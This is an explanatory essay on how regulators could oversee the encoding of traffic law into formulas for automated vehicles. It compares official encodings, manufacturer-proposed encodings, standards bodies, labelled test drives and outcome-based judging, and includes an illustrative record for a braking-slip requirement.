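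Manufacturers must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. From June 2025 to July 2026, the agency's follow-up on crash reports, including those for driver-assistance systems, contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Crash reports are a poor way to find a misinterpreted rule that seldom leads to a crash. For example, Tesla's rolling-stop feature was in use for about 15 months, and the company knew of no related crashes.

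## Ways for certification bodies to govern the translation

To find misread rules before approval instead of waiting for crash reports, a certification body could publish official encodings, review the manufacturer's own, or adopt encodings that a standards body has agreed on. It could also publish drives labelled lawful or unlawful and leave the formulas to manufacturers, or ignore encodings and judge only how vehicles perform.

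Each option has to settle who bears the consequences if an encoding is wrong and deal with manufacturers' incentive to prefer a lenient reading. It also has to account for new court rulings and for differences in traffic law between jurisdictions, even though few authorities employ many people who understand both law and logic.

### Official encodings

*Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019), a paper for the British self-driving company Five AI, calls for a "Digital Highway Code", a public, machine-readable and complete set of traffic laws and driving conventions. The code would include exceptions, such as when a car may cross the centre line to get round an obstruction or what it may do if the traffic lights are broken. It would also cover courtesy, such as when to let another car merge.

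Each approval would apply to one set of operating conditions under one country's code. A manufacturer offering a system for motorways, cities and car parks in four countries would need 12 approvals, and a change to one country's code could reopen three of them. This would be laborious, but it would be clear which version of the code each approval covered.

In November 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked how regulators and developers could turn "analogue" road rules into digital code. Of the 93 respondents, 41 argued for closer collaboration and four against, according to the Scottish Law Commission's published analysis. John Parkin, a professor at the University of the West of England, objected that the state should not pay for a digital rule book. Another respondent feared regulatory capture, in which companies steer their regulator. The carmakers'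 association SMMT warned that the work could delay progress and favour latecomers over companies that had already invested in interpreting the rules.

The two Commissions concluded that no code can set precise rules for every instance, because nobody can predict all future situations. They instead suggested a forum where developers and regulators would discuss unclear terms under an independent chair. Their conclusion rules out the complete code that Koopman and colleagues want, but an authority could still encode some of the rules.

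Even a partial code can run into problems that only a legislature can solve. A British statute of 1988 lets drivers go onto the pavement to save a life, but an 1835 Act that applies in England and Wales contains a similar offence without that exception. An official encoding that includes the exception would permit something the older Act forbids, while one that omits it would forbid a manoeuvre that 64 of 124 respondents wanted to allow when it avoids a collision.

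China has gone further towards official encodings. The lane-change formula that Wan and colleagues checked against a state machine came from a joint project of Huawei and a Ministry of Public Security research institute. Wan and colleagues propose that companies submit data on a vehicle's movements and surroundings to an authorised organisation, which would evaluate it with digital rules. Whoever writes a rule can make it stricter by changing a parameter. For example, a car that moves left twice within eight seconds violates the rule if the interval is ten seconds but complies if it is seven, so one edit can change the result for every vehicle tested.

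Official encodings also need official conventions for running them. Wan and colleagues usually start checking three seconds into a simulation, so that the car's controls can settle. Violations before then do not count, and manufacturers and the public would need to know that.

As with China's 398 test criteria, a mistake in an official encoding would affect every manufacturer. A manufacturer could also reasonably argue that it should not be punished for following the authority's formula. A court could still apply the statute instead, unless the legislature had given the formula legal force.

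### Encodings proposed by the manufacturer

At present, the manufacturer normally does the translation. TRB's *I Didn't Fight the Law, We all Won* (2023) announced a US conference session in which participants would translate a road rule while playing the compliance officer of a self-driving company. Parkin would leave this work with manufacturers, who would have to demonstrate that they comply with the existing rules. An authority could govern the translation by requiring the safety case to include each encoding and the reasons for it, and by refusing to consider any compliance rate until an assessor had accepted the encoding.

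The assessor would often face a lenient reading backed by a respectable legal argument. *Formalisation Memories* (Qiu, Lu and Schafer, 2024) gives an example from the UK Highway Code. Rule 152 advises drivers to drive slowly and carefully wherever they can expect "pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars". Read literally, the "and" would let a car speed past children playing between parked cars as long as there was no cyclist. The drafters surely meant "or", but a manufacturer could reply that breaking the rule can contribute to a criminal conviction, and that courts resolve ambiguity in criminal law in favour of the accused.

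The manufacturer's argument is weaker than Qiu and colleagues suggest, because the rule says "should", which the Code uses for advice. But the assessor needs a lawyer's help to give that answer. Competition adds to the pressure. Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, told the Law Commissions that any tolerance above the speed limit would effectively become the new limit as manufacturers competed for customers.

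Qiu and colleagues also argue that cars with different encodings of the same rule are likely to collide because they cannot reason about each other's interpretations as human drivers do. This seems overstated. An ADS already has to predict human drivers who interpret the rules in many ways, and it can respond to a car's movements without knowing which formula produced them.

Reviewing manufacturers' proposed encodings can take as long as writing official ones. Suppose ten manufacturers each submit encodings for 111 rules, the number the German Aerospace Center team formalised, and an assessor needs three hours for each encoding. The reviews would take 3,330 hours, nearly two years of work for one person. An authority would need the same time to produce official encodings if writing and checking each one took 30 hours. To treat all ten manufacturers alike, the assessor would also have to settle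 on one acceptable range of readings for each rule. The authority would then have interpreted the law already, so it might as well publish the result.

### Encodings agreed in a standards body

Fisher and colleagues describe standards as documents, usually written by a panel of experts, that give guidance on how to prove compliance. Singapore published one for automated driving in January 2019. According to the Scottish Law Commission, it ranks safety above traffic flow and covers cases such as crossing double white lines to pass an illegally parked car. A standard like this could save each developer from having to choose a priority order in the earlier example of a broken-down vehicle blocking the lane.

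*ADS and Traffic Regulations Voluntary Specifications Development Playbook* (Garrett, Ma and Monteiro, 2024) sets out a plan for the United States in which a working group would write a voluntary specification for traffic-rule data and later hand it to a standards organisation. The group could include legislators' staff, traffic engineers, police, prosecutors and ADS developers. The plan leaves open whether the specification would contain the text of statutes, rules for interpreting them, or standard interpretations. If it contained only the text, every developer would still have to write its own encodings.

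The plan builds on a prototype database that the US Federal Highway Administration began developing in 2019. The agency's *Chapter 5. Use Cases* describes how an automated system could request interpreted rules for its location and receive the manoeuvres they cover, with the constraints on each. A right turn at traffic lights is the same manoeuvre in Connecticut as in California, and only the conditions for making it may differ. One formula with a parameter for each state could cover both.

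Parameters do not help where the law gives no number. For example, the model traffic code that states may base their laws on forbids following more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". The agency acknowledges that a police officer could stop an ADS because its algorithm set a following distance that seemed too short.

In *Chapter 6. Implications for Implementation*, the Federal Highway Administration estimates that a national database would hold between 50,000 and 100 million regulations. In the Scania project, agreeing on and formalising a requirement took about an hour and a half of meetings. At that pace, even 50,000 regulations would take 75,000 hours, or about forty years of full-time meetings. The agency favours a decentralised system so that no single body carries the burden, and it left a full translation of the statutes out of the prototype.

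Agreeing on standards also takes time. Garrett and colleagues use an American specification for roadworks data as a precedent. Work on it ran from 2018 to 2022 before standards organisations took it up, even though a list of closed lanes raises few disputes about meaning. Qiu and colleagues doubt that national standards bodies have the expertise, resources or procedures to encode constantly changing laws in such detail.

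Agreement among experts also doesn't give an encoding the force of law. The Federal Highway Administration points out that the American model code represents a historical consensus but has no legal standing. If a court rejected an encoding from a voluntary standard, every company that had adopted it would be using a faulty encoding at the same time. Manufacturers could also agree on a lenient reading, which is a good reason to include police and prosecutors in the group.

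### Labelled drives instead of formulas

Koopman and colleagues combine their digital code with a shared catalogue of test scenarios. Developers would submit scenarios to the certification authority, which might accept one because it is likely to occur in the operating conditions, or because more than one developer's system has passed it. Independent test houses would then test every candidate system on the whole catalogue.

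Developers could keep the scenarios they submit private. A company that failed a private scenario would learn only, for example, that its car had failed in an interaction with a cyclist. This limited feedback should discourage companies from tuning their software to the test. Privacy also gives companies a reason to submit hard scenarios, since these make the test harder for competitors. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that a very unlikely private scenario could unfairly block a company that had no details of it.

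Formulas are still necessary with the catalogue. A scenario sets up the road and the other traffic, but every system responds differently, and a program has to judge each response. Koopman and colleagues therefore add a publicly described test oracle, which requires someone to encode the rules.

An authority can label complete recorded drives instead of writing formulas. Each manufacturer would then have to run its own encodings on these drives and reproduce the labels. Lawyers could label the drives without learning formal logic, and the authority could add a labelled drive to reflect a new court decision.

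A range of formulas can fit the same labelled drives. Suppose the authority publishes two drives at 108 km/h, labelling a gap of 15 metres unlawful and a gap of 60 metres lawful. A manufacturer whose encoding requires 16 metres reproduces both labels. If the authority adds an unlawful drive at the same speed with a gap of 40 metres, the manufacturer has to require more than 40, but it can still choose 41.

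Keeping some labelled drives secret would make this harder, but it would be unfair in a way that secret driving tests are not. A company can reasonably be required to show that its car copes with unfamiliar situations, but it should not fail because of an interpretation of the law that the authority has never published.

### Judging only outcomes

Five AI told the Law Commissions that a digital code should specify what a vehicle must achieve and leave the method open. One of its examples was a limit on the risk of harming a pedestrian. The encodings could then stay private, and developers could adopt methods that no regulator had thought of.

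The Commissions' consultation paper gives an example of how an authority might respond when a self-driving car breaks a traffic rule. In the Scottish Law Commission's summary, a speed camera catches a car driving itself at 37 mph in a 30 mph area, and investigators find out why. If the highway authority failed to communicate a temporary limit, the remedy may be better signs. If the software is at fault, a safety agency could impose sanctions on the company responsible, from an improvement notice to withdrawal of the approval. The agency would therefore hold the manufacturer responsible for its misreading only after the car had broken the law on a public road.

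Serious outcomes are too rare to provide quick evidence. Koopman and colleagues report one serious injury for every 12.6 million miles driven in the UK in 2016. To show with 95% confidence that an ADS does no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 38 million miles without a single serious injury. A thousand cars each driving 100 miles a day would need more than a year, and the software would probably change in the meantime.

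An authority could instead count traffic violations, which are much more common. But a program that counts violations needs an encoding of every rule it checks, so the authority would again have to decide whose encoding to use.

### Choosing between the options

| | Official encodings | Manufacturer proposes | Standards body | Labelled drives | Outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears an error | The authority and all manufacturers | The manufacturer, and the assessor who accepted it | All users of the standard | The authority for a wrong label, otherwise the manufacturer | The manufacturer, after harm or a violation |
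| Room for a lenient reading | None for one manufacturer alone | Wide, unless the assessor objects | Only by common agreement | Between the labels | Wide |
| New case law | The authority edits one formula. | Every manufacturer revises its own. | It waits for the next edition. | The authority adds or relabels a drive. | It enters through lawsuits and sanctions. |
| Differences between countries | One set of formulas per country | One submission per country | Shared formulas with national values | The same drives with national labels | Injury rates are comparable, violations less so. |
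| Staff the authority needs | Lawyers and logicians, mostly at the start | Reviewers for every submission | A few people for several years | Lawyers, but few logicians | Investigators and statisticians |

For most authorities, the most practical arrangement is probably for manufacturers to propose encodings and the authority to test them on public labelled drives. The manufacturer would remain responsible for its formula, and the authority would use its limited legal expertise on concrete cases. Official encodings make sense where the law already specifies a number, or where manufacturers' readings differ so much that testing on labelled drives cannot reconcile them.

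The right method also depends on what the assessor is judging. Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers, for reactions, rules and principles, and discuss certification separately for each. Keeping a steady speed is a reaction, which engineers can test against numbers. Stopping at a red light is a rule and needs an encoding. Deciding when to drive through a red light for an ambulance involves principles, so a lawyer's judgement on labelled drives is likely to be more reliable than a formula.

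### Formalisation memories

Manufacturers and authorities could reuse earlier encodings of traffic rules. Translators use databases called translation memories, which store sentences with their earlier translations and suggest a match when a similar sentence comes up. Qiu and colleagues propose a "formalisation memory" for traffic rules, which would store the text of a rule, an encoding of it, and any rival encoding with the reasons for it. For Rule 152, developers would find both the "and" and the "or" version.

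Participation would be voluntary, and developers could still choose either version. But they would know about the alternative, and Qiu and colleagues think developers would arguably have a duty to document why they deviated from it. Entries could be grouped by the problem they solve, such as what to do when something comes too close to the car. A team working on a Dutch rule about cyclists could then start from a British one.

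Copying can also spread mistakes. To formalise Rule 152, Qiu and colleagues restate it as "if there are pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars", although the original concerns streets where these are likely to be. Neither the "and" nor the "or" version of the restated rule covers a pedestrian who has not yet appeared, so a developer who compared only those two would not notice the omission. Qiu and colleagues cite similar warnings that reusing standard solutions in legislation could spread one mistake through a whole legal system, and that drafters might force a new problem to fit an old answer.

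Companies may also be reluctant to contribute. Koopman and colleagues describe discovering safety requirements as a huge investment and a source of competitive advantage, and the same probably applies to writing careful encodings. An authority could overcome this by making publication a condition of approval. Manufacturers could then search the memory for the most lenient encoding any assessor had accepted, but assessors could find the stricter ones just as easily.

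### A record for each encoding

Under any option that involves encodings, an assessor needs to see how a formula was developed. The Federal Highway Administration's database design is a useful model for tracking changes. Each entry has a period of validity and a reference to the entry it replaced, and a log shows who changed what and when. With similar records, an assessor could find out which version of an encoding was used to evaluate a past simulation and rerun the simulation under the current version.

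The table illustrates what a full record could contain, using the requirement to mitigate slippage and the readings discussed earlier. The 15 km/h and 75% figures come from UN Regulation No. 13-H, and everything else is invented.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Source text and version | "The vehicle shall mitigate slippage." Manufacturer's braking requirements, issue 4 |
| Chosen reading | Limit how long each wheel slips under braking, and require strong braking. |
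| Encoding | At 15 km/h or more, no wheel's slip ratio exceeds 0.2 for longer than 0.3 s at a stretch, or for more than 0.4 s in total within any second. In a full-force stop, the car reaches at least 75% of the deceleration that friction allows. |
| Rejected readings and reasons | Bound: forbids short peaks in a good stop. Recovery to 0.1: penalises tyres that brake best at 0.12. Speed cap: concerns bends and has its own record. Course: allows a car to slide straight ahead with locked wheels. |
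| Terms | Slip ratio applies to each wheel separately. Speed is the simulator's true speed, not the wheel sensors' estimate. |
| Origin of thresholds | 15 km/h and 75%: Regulation No. 13-H. 0.2: tyre tests. 0.3 s and 0.4 s: engineering judgement |
| Assumptions | Level road, equal friction under all wheels, approved tyres, 100 samples per second |
| Separating drives | A, B and C (next table) |
| Known weakness | Both front wheels may lock for 0.3 s. At 20 m/s, the car then travels 6 m without steering. |
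| Sign-off | Brake engineer, safety manager and independent assessor, with dates |
| Triggers for revision | New tyres or brake software, an amendment to Regulation No. 13-H, or a skid that the monitor passed |

The drives on which two formulas give different verdicts are the easiest part of the record for an outsider to check. In this illustration, the engineers' first formula set only one limit on slip, 0.3 seconds at a stretch. Reviewers then judged three drives on which that formula and an alternative gave different verdicts.

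| Drive | First formula | Alternative | Reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: slip peaks at 0.30 for 0.15 s, then settles at 0.12 | satisfied | Never above 0.2: violated | Acceptable |
| B: the left front wheel slips above 0.2 for 0.2 s, then the right front wheel for 0.2 s | satisfied | Highest slip of any wheel: violated | Acceptable, because one front wheel always grips |
| C: a wheel locks for 0.25 s, grips for an instant and locks for another 0.25 s | satisfied | At most 0.4 s in total per second: violated | Unacceptable |

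The engineers added the limit on total slip time because of Drive C. They chose 0.4 seconds instead of 0.3 after looking at an ordinary anti-lock stop. If slip rises and falls evenly between 0.08 and 0.25 every 0.2 seconds, it is above 0.2 for about 0.29 seconds in each second. With a peak of 0.26, that time rises to 0.33 seconds, so a limit of 0.3 would have failed a good stop because its peak slip was 0.01 higher.

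A manufacturer could fill in such a record as a formality, rejecting only readings that nobody would defend. An assessor can counter this by adding a rival reading and a separating drive of their own. Completing full records for hundreds of rules would also take a lot of work, so an authority might require them only where a rule contains a vague term or a mistake could injure someone.

Companies may want to keep their thresholds confidential. Koopman and colleagues favour independent test houses partly because these, unlike government bodies, would not be subject to freedom-of-information law. That protects trade secrets, but it would prevent the public from learning how a company interprets traffic law. For legal requirements, an authority could publish the chosen interpretation and its thresholds while keeping the tyre data and test results confidential.

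### Discretion the law left open

Legislators often leave a rule vague on purpose. A phrase like "reasonable and prudent" lets police and courts consider facts that no drafter could foresee. The Law Commissions' consultation paper notes that even road rules that seem straightforward have implicit exceptions, which depend on common sense, personal values and the discretion of prosecutors. Fixing a formula in advance removes that discretion.

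In an extreme example from Qiu and colleagues, a police officer finds a car outside a school with a bomb on the back seat and drives it away as fast as possible. The general law on necessity excuses the speeding, although the speed limit rule itself contains no exception. Under a formula for the speed limit, the drive would count as a violation, and adding "unless necessary" would still leave necessity to be defined. An official formula might also influence cases it was not written for. If an authority published a minimum gap of 54 metres for automated cars, courts might begin to hold human drivers to the same figure.

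An ADS has to choose a following distance on every trip, so its developer decides how to set that distance before the car leaves the factory. If no authority examines that decision, the written law still leaves the distance open, but the company has set it in software that police and legislators cannot see. Every car in the fleet then applies the same choice, whereas a human driver who misjudges a gap does so in only one car.

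This is a strong argument for making manufacturers disclose their encodings, but a weaker one for official formulas. A court can reject a disclosed encoding as easily as a driver's excuse, while an official formula with legal force would bind the court. Disclosure is also limited, because the software of a car whose neural network learned to drive from examples may contain no explicit following distance. But the manufacturer's test program still has to contain one, and an assessor can measure the gaps the car keeps.

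An authority can also preserve some discretion by fixing only the clear cases. At 108 km/h, it might declare following distances below 16 metres unlawful and those above 60 metres lawful, and leave everything in between to officers and courts. A manufacturer that programmed a distance of 45 metres would know that it might have to defend its choice.
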